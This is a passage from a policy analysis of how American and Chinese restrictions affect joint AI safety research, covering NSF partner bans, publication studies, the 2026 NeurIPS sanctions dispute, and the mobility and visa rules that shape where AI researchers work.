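The NSF's ban depends on the partner's employer, not on the subject of the work. Suppose an American team with an NSF grant wants to write a shared incident definition with Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. The university is on a US restriction list, according to *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026), an article on DXY, a Chinese website for doctors. The ban would stop this work, even though it falls in the safest row of the table. The ban would allow the same team to build a test of hacking ability with an unlisted Chinese university, although export law might restrict parts of the project.

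In mid-July DXY found no separate entries for Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang universities. That may have changed by 1 August, when China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had expanded its research blacklist to include some of China's most prominent universities. A longer list would block more harmless projects as well as more risky ones.

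In *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Hu (2026) objects that the Section 1260H list only keeps companies out of the US military supply chain. The list includes Baidu, which develops AI models, and the carmaker BYD. An NSF-funded researcher could not use the grant to work with Baidu's engineers on how to report failures of the company's chatbot. Hu's objection does not depend on trusting the Chinese government.

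Lists do have some advantages. Names are easy to check, and Moolenaar, who introduced the House bill, calls the NSF's approach "straightforward", according to Quaggin. The partner's identity also matters whatever the topic, so a rule that considered only the topic would miss some risks. For example, staff from a military university might join a harmless project on incident reports and use the contact to learn about their colleagues' other work.

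Canada already has a rule that considers both the partner and the topic. But its list of sensitive technologies puts AI and big data in a single category, so a form for reporting AI incidents and a test of a model's hacking ability could count as the same subject. A rule based on the Bucknall framework would have to draw much finer distinctions between topics.

### Whether officials can judge topics

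Officials could reply that such distinctions are impractical for an agency with thousands of projects. The NSF's letter comes close to making this argument, since it rejects mitigation and cites reduced paperwork as a reason for the ban. Judging projects by topic requires someone to understand each proposal and notice if the project later changes.

The framework gives this reply some support, because risks vary so much within each area. Counting the chips in a data centre and building a checking device into them are both verification, but their risks are very different. An official who approved everything called "verification" would approve some risky projects.

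Officials could publish a short list of activities open to any partner, such as writing scoring guides and formats for incident reports, and a second list of activities closed to rivals, such as sharing weapons-related test questions. Only projects that fall between the two lists would then need expert review. The EU already does something similar when it opens one AI funding call to all associated countries and restricts another.

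This would take more work than checking names. Some researchers would describe their projects misleadingly to get onto the open list, so the agency would have to inspect a sample of projects. That seems manageable for joint AI safety research but would be much harder for all of American science.

### Later work and newer proposals

Later publications have cited the paper in support of cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites it for the point that rivals have cooperated before. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of scientists, cites it when naming areas where competitors could usefully work together. It compares such competitors to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share safety information. The areas it names include certain risk evaluations as well as verification and risk-management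 standards, so its view of cooperation is somewhat more optimistic than that of Bucknall and colleagues.

The framework's largest weakness is that it weighs the risks of collaboration but not the benefits. Working together on protocols may be safe partly because the partners learn little that is new, whereas a joint test of a dangerous ability might prevent a disaster. A government that chose only the lowest-risk topics could hold many meetings without making models any safer.

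The newer American proposals mostly avoid joint research. For the US–China talks agreed in May 2026, Sheehan proposed "AI safety in parallel". Each country would improve its own safety work for its own reasons, and the two would share information about threats and good practices without making binding commitments. Sheehan thinks these exchanges would also show each side how seriously the other takes a risk. Without them, leaders are likely to assume that their rival is ignoring safety.

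MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want technical experts to meet regularly, without bargaining over chips. They say the 2024 Geneva talks went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposed an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings and a working group on testing. RAND had already argued that risk-management procedures and incident reporting were safer subjects than technical research. It also thought Americans could learn from China, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

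All of this is closer to coordination than to collaboration, so grant rules would not affect most of it. But the talks need people who understand the technology, and Kimmel points out that many of these people work in companies, universities and nonprofits. Years of restrictions on joint research could leave both governments with fewer experts who know their counterparts.

### Secrecy as the tighter limit

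Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than research rules. Companies keep their best models and many of their safety findings private, and governments classify much of what they know about weapons and cyberattacks. Even if professors were free to work with anyone in Beijing, they might have little of importance to share.

Events in 2026 lend this view some support. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and that a US export control order in June restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. Neither decision involved a research grant. Also in June, the White House issued an executive order and a memorandum. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says these placed AI safety "firmly within a national security framework". This could well lead to more classified safety research.

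The grant rule sometimes limits collaboration more than secrecy does. Almost all Chinese models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, so an American academic can download and test one without permission. The grant rule is the obstacle if that academic wants a listed university to help with Chinese-language questions. Secrecy probably matters more for the newest American models and for weapons-related tests.

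Trust and politics limit cooperation too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a historical study by Jeffrey Ding, who found that rivals need more trust to share complex safety technologies than simple ones, because each side risks revealing secrets. Trust between the United States and China can disappear quickly for reasons unrelated to science. Kimmel recalls that China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect an American call on the defence hotline.

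### Where the views part

Supporters of exemption, restriction and selection by risk disagree on four questions of fact:

- Do the rules reduce joint work beyond the projects they forbid? Supporters of an exemption expect widespread over-compliance. The House committee thinks researchers have been too willing to collaborate.
- Are allies enough? Allied institutes can share sensitive tests at lower risk and can download Chinese models for themselves. But they can't repair those models for everyone who uses them, so they may still need Chinese developers to adopt their methods.
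- Is something else the tighter limit? If company secrecy, classification or politics would stop a project anyway, exempting it from research rules will achieve little.
- Can rivals work together without leaks? Bucknall and colleagues think the risk is small for protocols and for much of verification. The House committee believes that know-how passes between people who work together, whatever topic they have agreed on.

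## What publication data show about the effect of restrictions on joint research

American restrictions on working with China have probably reduced joint research, including research that the rules allowed. The best evidence comes from biomedicine between 2018 and 2021, when the scientists most exposed to the restrictions published only slightly fewer papers but received about 10% fewer citations. None of the main studies examines AI safety separately, and the newest American rules, such as the NSF's ban on listed partners, are too recent to appear in the data.

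### Difference-in-differences

The number of joint papers changes for many reasons besides restrictions, so counting them before and after a restriction isn't enough to show its effect. The strongest studies therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to the restriction with the change over the same period in a similar unexposed group.

Suppose a government starts investigating scientists who work with China. These invented figures are the average number of papers per scientist in the three years before the investigations began and the three years after.

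| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists with Chinese partners | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Scientists with other foreign partners | 8 | 10 | +2 |

Members of the first group published one more paper each after the investigations began, while members of the second group published two more. If the first group would otherwise have gained two as well, its members would have published 12 papers each instead of 11. On that assumption, the investigations reduced their output by about 8%.

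Nobody can observe what the first group would have done without the investigations, so researchers check whether the two groups followed similar trends before they began. They also look for other events that might have affected only one group. In studies of China, the main worry is the pandemic, which disrupted work with Chinese laboratories soon after the American investigations began.

### The NIH investigations

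In August 2018, Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote to American universities calling for investigations into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. By July 2021, the disclosed cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and about 90% concerned resources or activities in China. Some scientists lost their grants or jobs. The investigations were mostly about failures to disclose foreign support, and collaboration with China remained legal.

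*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) followed two groups of scientists from 2015 to 2021. The first group was 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 scientists who had published with partners in other foreign countries but not in China. The study adjusted for earlier productivity and for whether a scientist was Asian.

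After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison group's record, and citations to their biomedical papers fell by about 10%. Their total number of papers hardly changed, but citations to their work as a whole also fell by about 10%.

The two groups had followed similar trends before the investigations, and the gap between them started to change in 2019, before the pandemic. Leaving out papers about COVID-19 made no difference. The losses were larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and in fields with more US–China collaboration. The pandemic could explain the larger losses in fields with more collaboration, but it is a less obvious explanation for those in NIH-funded fields.

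The reason for the fall in citations is less clear. The papers may have been worse, or other scientists may have become reluctant to cite them, and Jia and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. They found similar falls for papers in the top 100 journals and in other journals.

The scientists' joint papers with China declined, and their papers with other countries did not increase to make up for it. This suggests that allies cannot easily replace Chinese collaborators, though three years may be too short to build new partnerships.

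Jia and colleagues also compared whole fields and found that American and Chinese output both grew more slowly, relative to 48 other countries, in fields where the estimated losses were larger. The relationship was steeper for China, so a supporter of restrictions might count this as a success. But the finding is a correlation between fields and could have other causes.

### Beyond biomedicine

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics as a whole. It dates the start of the US–China tensions to 2016, when hostile language about China increased during the US presidential campaign. The 2025 revision reports that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8–11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing. Researchers in China who had relied on American science saw little or no decline.

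Flynn and colleagues looked at the output of individual researchers, which is more direct evidence than a comparison of fields. Their results suggest that the United States lost more than the other country did.

They also found that scientists in China cited American research less after 2016, especially recent and leading work, while American citations of Chinese research stayed the same on average. This may explain part of the fall in citations after the NIH investigations. American scientists with Chinese partners probably have more readers in China than their colleagues do, so they would lose more citations when scientists there cited less American work.

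The study infers ethnicity from names, which misclassifies some people. It also treats policy, political language and public opinion as a single change, so it can't show how much of the loss came from any particular rule.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) cover computing more directly in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*. They matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were all outside China. After tensions rose, which they date to 2019, the scientists with Chinese ties received 17.5% less US federal funding a year than expected from the comparison group's record.

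They were also more likely to leave research. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the other group. The departures were concentrated in engineering and computing and in the mathematical and physical sciences. Li and colleagues counted scientists as having left if they published nothing for three years in a row. In AI, that definition could include people who took jobs at companies that keep their research secret, so it may overstate how many stopped doing research.

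Many scientists who stayed changed their research topic. Li and colleagues mention Gang Chen, an MIT professor who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Among scientists who changed topic more substantially, those with Chinese ties lost no more federal funding than the comparison group. In the most politically sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and particle physics, changing topic did not protect funding. Scientists who change topic may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the change itself may not have protected their funding.

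A change of topic is easy to miss in publication counts. If a specialist in testing AI models moved to medical imaging and published just as many papers, the count would not show that AI safety had lost a researcher.

### The break after 1914

The First World War almost ended contact between scientists on opposing sides. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The war delayed the delivery of foreign journals and stopped many international conferences. Afterwards, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted those from Germany and its wartime partners.

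Citations to recent research from the opposing side fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Citations to the opposing side's prewar research did not fall disproportionately. Scientists were therefore probably unaware of the opposing side's new work, since a political refusal to cite it should have reduced citations to older papers too.

Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the opposing side, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%.

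A modern ban on joint projects does far less harm to published science. An evaluator in Shanghai can read an American paper online the day it appears, so a 30% loss would be a poor forecast for open research on testing methods. The comparison is closer for unpublished knowledge, such as a red team's attacks on a model's safeguards, though the team might have kept those secret even without a ban.

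### Evidence for over-compliance

The NIH investigations are a good test of over-compliance because they left joint research legal. The disclosed cases involved 214 scientists, equal to about 0.6% of the size of the group with Chinese ties. Even if all 214 had stopped publishing, this could explain only part of a 10% average fall in citations. Jia and colleagues also found losses at most universities, and the losses were no larger at those with publicly reported investigations.

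Their interviews with 12 scientists help explain why. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some said they could technically keep both their Chinese partners and their US government funding, but feared that any reporting mistake would bring intense scrutiny. They also had to consult university administrators often because the rules kept changing. So they felt they had to choose between the funding and the partners. The sample was too small to show how common this was, and it was not random.

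A larger survey had similar results. According to ABC17 News, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) asked 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities about their experience under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. A majority felt a chilling effect from possible investigations. The survey also found that the programme discouraged experienced scientists from seeking federal grants, especially in engineering and computer science. Some of the scientists may have stopped applying, which is another possible explanation for the 17.5% fall in federal funding.

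Computer scientists describe similar behaviour today. A professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China, a news magazine, in 2026 that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side." His research is public, but he is careful about contact with colleagues in China because he fears unwanted attention. Mengye Ren of New York University told the magazine that people worry whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

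Over-compliance explains only part of this. Flynn and colleagues found effects on ethnically Chinese researchers who had no professional ties to China, and many of the changes began before the main policies. They conclude that perceived hostility was the main cause. Researchers who leave the United States because they feel unwelcome are not misreading a rule, so clearer rules might not persuade them to stay.

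Clearer rules would help where university administrators stop harmless projects because they can't tell what is allowed. But a longer list of Chinese institutions could make the problem worse where scientists of Chinese descent expect suspicion.

### Joint papers on AI

US–China co-authorship had started to fall across science as a whole by 2021. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) reports a drop in joint papers and in the number of authors who held positions in both countries, and attributes the drop more to politics than to the pandemic. Scientists in China still co-wrote more biomedical papers with American scientists in 2021 than scientists in any other country did, according to ABC17 News.

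Joint research on AI seems to have followed the same course. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that the AI partnership between China and the United States peaked in 2019. She told The Wire China that researchers are forming two clusters, one around each country.

The share of all papers that are joint has also declined, but this is weaker evidence of restriction than it may seem. If Chinese researchers publish many more papers with each other, the share they write with Americans falls even when the number of joint papers stays the same. Corresponding authors in China wrote 40% of the roughly 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double the 2020 figure.

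Ren's impression is that there have been "very few, if any" collaborations between American and Chinese researchers. This is hard to reconcile with Bucknall and colleagues' earlier finding that they collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. Ren may be describing a recent change, or just the people he knows.

For AI safety, the co-authorship data that Bucknall and colleagues cite end in 2022, when China was still the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers despite the NIH investigations and the China Initiative. But China could have stayed first while the number of joint papers fell, and the data are too old to show the effects of any of the 2025 and 2026 bans.

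### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety depends less on government grants than biomedicine does, because companies and philanthropists pay for much of the work. Since Jia and colleagues found larger losses in fields that relied more on NIH funding, restrictions should have a smaller direct effect on AI safety.

Private funding gives only partial protection. The fall in citations after 2018 also affected papers without NIH funding, but less. Professors with private grants still have to deal with the same university lawyers as colleagues with federal grants.

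Researchers in the two fields also need different things from their partners. Several of the scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed depended on laboratories and equipment in China. AI evaluators can test most Chinese models in their own countries, and need Chinese partners mainly for language skills and contacts with developers.

Publication data also miss much of what makes safety work useful. A red-team report that leads a company to fix a serious flaw might never become a paper, and an incident report almost certainly won't. The studies are therefore most informative about the science of evaluation, where researchers publish their methods and results. Even there, citations measure influence on other scientists, which may have little to do with whether a test prevents harm.

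The modern studies are all about China and do not cover restrictions between allies, such as the period when British and Swiss researchers lost full access to EU funding. This makes it hard to predict how a domestic-first rule would affect American work with Britain or Canada. After 1914, scientists cited research from allied countries less, though the decline was smaller than for enemy research, and Iaria and colleagues found no significant loss of output from the decline in citations to allied research.

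### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026, a legal mistake by the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) showed how quickly over-compliance can provoke retaliation. NeurIPS is one of the largest meetings in AI research, and its 2026 programme includes an invited talk on aligning AI agents with human values. An American foundation runs the conference, so NeurIPS has to follow US sanctions law even when it meets abroad.

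On 23 March the foundation published a handbook for authors. It said NeurIPS could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), this was the first time the conference had explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions.

The handbook linked to a search tool from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The tool covers many more restrictions than the law required NeurIPS to apply. It includes dozens of Chinese organisations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The handbook implied that these organisations and their collaborators could not submit papers.

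#### Boycott and correction

On 25 March, the China Computer Federation called for a boycott of NeurIPS, urging Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to the conference or review for it. In the statement, reproduced by Huanqiu (2026), the Chinese-language website of the Global Times, the federation also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended venues. Some researchers outside China joined the protest. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review papers that year.

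NeurIPS apologised on 27 March. In NeurIPS's *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), the organisers blame a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and say they never intended to go beyond their legal obligations. The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only "Specially Designated Nationals", the people and organisations on OFAC's main sanctions list, and anyone who represents or is affiliated with them. Institutions that OFAC lists only under its other programmes may submit. (The policy also places OFAC in the State Department, although it belongs to the Treasury.)

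On the same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national science body, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer fund travel to NeurIPS 2026 and would redirect the money to Chinese conferences or to international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It also said it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements when scientists applied for its projects. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes CAST's complaint that the conference had brought "political hegemony into academic exchanges". CAST kept these measures in place after the apology, according to The Wire China.

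The conference mistakenly adopted an overly broad rule for four days, but papers were not due until May, so the rule probably excluded none. The retaliation lasted longer and directly harmed Chinese scientists, who lost travel money and credit for their work.

The Chinese measures seem to have caused over-compliance too. A Chinese scientist who used to help run the NeurIPS review process told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. CAST had not forbidden anyone to submit, and it said it would still recognise the academic influence of papers that Chinese scholarly societies had fairly evaluated.

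Sanctions law has confused scientific publishers before. The Transmitter notes that OFAC once ruled that journals needed the government's permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes, then reversed the ruling in 2004. The NeurIPS case differs because the government had not asked for the broader restriction. The foundation imposed it by mistake, whereas over-compliance more often comes from fear of a penalty.

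#### Whether Chinese participation fell

Chinese researchers had a large presence at NeurIPS before the dispute. NeurIPS reports that its 2025 conference received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed the institutions behind all the accepted papers and found that Chinese and American institutions accounted for a substantial share. The Wire China, citing the same group's work, reports that China overtook the United States that year and that Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor.

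It is still unclear whether Chinese submissions to NeurIPS fell in 2026. Attendance figures will come later, because the conference runs from 6 to 12 December. Many researchers still sought to take part despite the boycott. NeurIPS (2026) reports receiving 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than in 2025, but the total does not show how many had Chinese organisers. The 2026 conference is also the first to be held on three continents, which may have attracted more proposals.

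Some prominent Chinese researchers did take part. The organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, was due to speak on 8 December. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes him as the first serving scholar from a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. These examples don't show what thousands of less prominent authors decided. Losing credit with CAST does less harm to a famous scientist than to a young researcher who needs a grant.

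Difference-in-differences could help here too. A researcher could compare the change in China's share of NeurIPS papers between 2025 and 2026 with the change at a similar conference that had no such dispute, such as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In April 2026, mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contributions from ICLR's top 50 institutions, according to the South China Morning Post. Those papers were submitted before the dispute, so they could serve as a baseline for ICLR in 2027. But people who avoided NeurIPS may have sent the same papers to ICLR, and the comparison would then exaggerate how much research was lost.

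## What mobility data show about where AI researchers go

Researchers who move abroad take knowledge with them, including much that they never publish. Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 are still there, but China now keeps a much larger share of the researchers it educates. That change began years before the visa and travel rules of 2026, so those rules can explain little of it.

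### Why movement matters to safety research

Some skills are hard to learn from a paper. New red team members, for example, learn to tell a lucky attack from a real weakness by working alongside experienced colleagues.

People who move also tend to keep their old contacts. *Voices of Innovation*, a survey of AI researchers in the United States by Georgetown University's CSET, found that those born or educated abroad were generally more likely than others to collaborate often with people from their probable country of origin. Ties to former classmates and colleagues could explain this, but so could a shared language. It also found that top researchers of every background collaborated most with China, which CSET considers unsurprising given how much AI research China produces. Migration therefore probably helps collaborations start, though many start without it.

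### The Global AI Talent Tracker

The main dataset on where AI researchers go comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) updates a first edition from 2020. Both editions sample authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS and treat them as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. They define a researcher's country of origin as the country of their first degree. The first edition covered 675 authors from the 2019 conference, and the second covered authors from 2022.

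In 2026 The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the 2025 conference. The table combines its results with the earlier figures, some of which come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| Group | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
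|---|---|---|---|
| All authors: first degree in China | 29% | 47% | About half |
| All authors: working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| All authors: working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree: stayed in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |
| Authors at American institutions: first degree in China | 27% | 38% | 35% |

The American share fell because research grew much faster inside China, so the decline doesn't mean that Chinese researchers left the United States. Authors with a Chinese first degree who worked at American institutions made up about 16% of the 2019 sample and 11% of the 2025 sample, but NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025. If the average paper had at least as many authors in 2025 as in 2019, the number of these authors more than doubled.

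The tracker infers nationality from a researcher's first degree, which is an imperfect guide, as MacroPolo (2019) acknowledged in an earlier study. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and took a first degree in Boston counts as American. Another weakness is that the NeurIPS sample would exaggerate China's lead. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work for companies that publish little.

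### Who stays in the United States

Nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed there for at least five years, according to a CSET study cited by The New York Times.

Sheehan and Zhuang checked whether this had changed. The 2019 sample included 100 researchers at American institutions whose first degrees were from China. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, 10 had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdocs. There was clearly no mass return to China, although with a sample of only 100, the true share of similar researchers who stayed could be several points higher or lower.

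The follow-up does not cover people who arrived after 2019. Returning appears to have become more common, though most still stay abroad. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had gone back to China in 2019, compared with 28% in 2025.

A June 2026 Hoover Institution study covered the 356 people who wrote seven main papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. Of the 271 whose affiliations were known, 53.5% had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. People who write papers for a Chinese company are likely to live in China, so the 70.3% figure is not a return rate for Chinese researchers in general. The 53.5% figure is more informative because it means DeepSeek built models close to the best in the world with a staff who had mostly never worked or studied abroad.

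### AI safety researchers

None of these datasets separates safety researchers from other AI researchers. They probably also miss many safety researchers, because their test results often do not appear in conference papers.

The Alignment Project's applicant figures are only a partial measure of mobility because they record where applicants' institutions are, so a Chinese citizen at a British university counts under Britain. AISI's red team has an American leader, but one appointment is little evidence about the rest of the staff.

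Safety researchers could be more or less mobile than other AI researchers. A few organisations in London and California offer many of the jobs, which gives people from elsewhere a strong reason to move, but security clearance requirements make some of those jobs harder for foreigners to take. Government institutes, companies and fellowship programmes could resolve the question by publishing how many of their researchers come from each country, without naming anyone.

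### American visa rules

#### The four-year limit

Foreign students and exchange visitors can generally stay in the United States as long as they comply with their visa terms, under a system called duration of status. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a rule to replace this system, starting 15 September, with fixed stays of no more than four years. Anyone who needed longer would have had to apply for an extension, or leave and get a new visa (McKenzie and Taylor, 2026, *FYI science policy news*).

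Four years is too short for most American doctorates. The median is 5.7 years across all fields, and about 97% of international students in physics and astronomy take more than four. A typical doctoral student would therefore have needed fresh permission for the last 20 months, and one who took seven years would have needed it for the last three years. (The reported plan to limit foreign early-career researchers at NIST was stricter still, at three years.)

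DHS described the cap as a way to check on students' progress, not to force them to finish in four years. It might well have approved most extensions, but a refusal or a long delay would have come late in the research, when the student was hardest to replace. The rule would also have barred graduate students on student visas from changing programmes. A physics doctoral student who wanted to switch to computer science and work on AI safety would have had to give up the idea or find another visa.

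The DHS rule limiting student visas to four years never took effect. Judge F. Dennis Saylor temporarily blocked it in September and struck it down on 16 November (Rahman, *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*, 2026). He ruled that DHS had exceeded its authority and had not justified abandoning the existing system (Inquisitr, *Federal judge overturns Trump's 4-year student visa limit*, 2026). DHS had defended the rule as a measure against fraud and threats to national security (The Dispute Index, *DHS duration of status rule vacated*, 2026).

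The dispute may still put students off. When Saylor first blocked the rule, Times Higher Education's *Trump’s four-year visa cap blocked in courts* (2026) warned that higher courts could overturn his decision. A student choosing between doctoral programmes in California and Beijing has to plan for the next six years, so a ruling that might not last is only partly reassuring.

#### The H-1B fee

Foreign graduates who want to work in the United States often need an H-1B, a visa for highly skilled workers. In 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. Judge Leo Sorokin voided the fee in June 2026 after 20 states challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

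Trump nevertheless extended the order in September, according to *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (Pavithran, 2026). The administration also introduced further limits on hiring skilled foreigners, according to *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026).

The administration has tried a second route. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), proposed in August, would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual H-1B cap. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are generally exempt from the cap, so the fee would fall mainly on companies. OpenAI or Google could easily afford it for an experienced red-teamer. A small company that tests other companies' models might hire an American instead, or leave the post empty.

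### Chinese travel limits

China has long restricted foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies. It now also restricts travel by some people in private AI companies, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of Bloomberg reporting. Leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval before they go abroad. In September officials told some executives that their spouses and children need approval too. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, who expect the government to extend the restrictions to more people over time.

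China also has new published travel rules, which took effect on 15 September, the day the American four-year limit was due to begin. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the authorities can stop citizens from leaving the country if those citizens endanger "industrial or technological security" or break the rules on technology imports and exports. Citizens who engage in illegal activities abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. According to Kyodo, the main targets are executives and engineers at technology companies, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign ones.

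Nobody outside the government knows how strictly officials will apply these rules. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that this will become clear only "after there are cases of implementation". Because Chinese law treats some technical cooperation as an export, an engineer who explained a restricted technique to foreign testers might risk an exit ban. The risk looks small for someone who discusses how to score a chatbot's answers, but the rules' vague wording could still lead people to be more cautious than the law requires.

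The approval requirement probably matters more for AI safety. The people who can repair a flaw in a Chinese model work for the company that made it, and some of them now need permission to attend a workshop in Singapore. They can still join video calls unless their employer objects, but a call is a poor substitute for testing a model together for several days, and an even poorer one for working in another laboratory for a year.

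The limits could also affect where researchers choose to live. Bloomberg suggests that Chinese researchers with international ambitions may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave. A researcher in California who is thinking of returning to China also has to consider that leaving again might be difficult. Rules meant to keep talent in China could therefore discourage some researchers from returning.

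### Rules, pay and politics

The H-1B fee, the four-year limit and the Chinese exit rules came too late to have caused most of the change in the tracker figures. The share of Chinese-educated authors who stayed in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025, and roughly two-thirds of that increase had happened by 2022, before any of these rules.

Older American rules may have contributed. From 2018, Chinese students faced visa restrictions and long renewal delays, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Then the pandemic closed both countries' borders. Even in late 2025, the number of daily flights between them was less than 30% of what it had been before the pandemic. A student who stayed in China in 2021 might have wanted to avoid the American visa process, or might have been unable to travel to the United States.

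India is a useful comparison because its researchers have not faced the same suspicion of spying as Chinese researchers. In 2019 nearly all of the Indian-educated researchers in the tracker worked abroad, but by 2022 a fifth had stayed in India. MacroPolo sees this as part of a wider pattern, in which the share of top AI researchers working outside their home country fell from 55% in 2019 to 42% in 2022. The pandemic and better jobs at home could explain why a smaller share of both Indian and Chinese researchers worked abroad, while tensions between Washington and Beijing could explain only the Chinese decline.

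Pay and opportunity have improved in China. The Economist reports that the Qiming Plan, a government recruitment scheme, offers salaries of over 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), plus research grants and help with housing. Leading American AI companies pay far more, so money alone is unlikely to bring back the most sought-after people. The growth of Chinese AI may matter more. Ten years ago, ambitious researchers usually had to go abroad to work on the most advanced systems, but now they can do that work in Chinese at DeepSeek or Alibaba. Early-career researchers who had recently returned told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being near family outweighed the drawbacks, which included long hours.

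Politics also pushes people away, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the rules. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. If Purdue withdrew the offers to avoid further trouble, it did more than the lawmakers had asked. Counts of refused visas would not include these students.

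All these influences grew during the same few years, so the tracker data can't show how much each contributed. The timing and the Indian figures suggest that growth at home would have kept more researchers in China even without American restrictions. Restrictions and suspicion probably kept still more there, especially students with offers from both countries.

### Whether less migration means less cooperation

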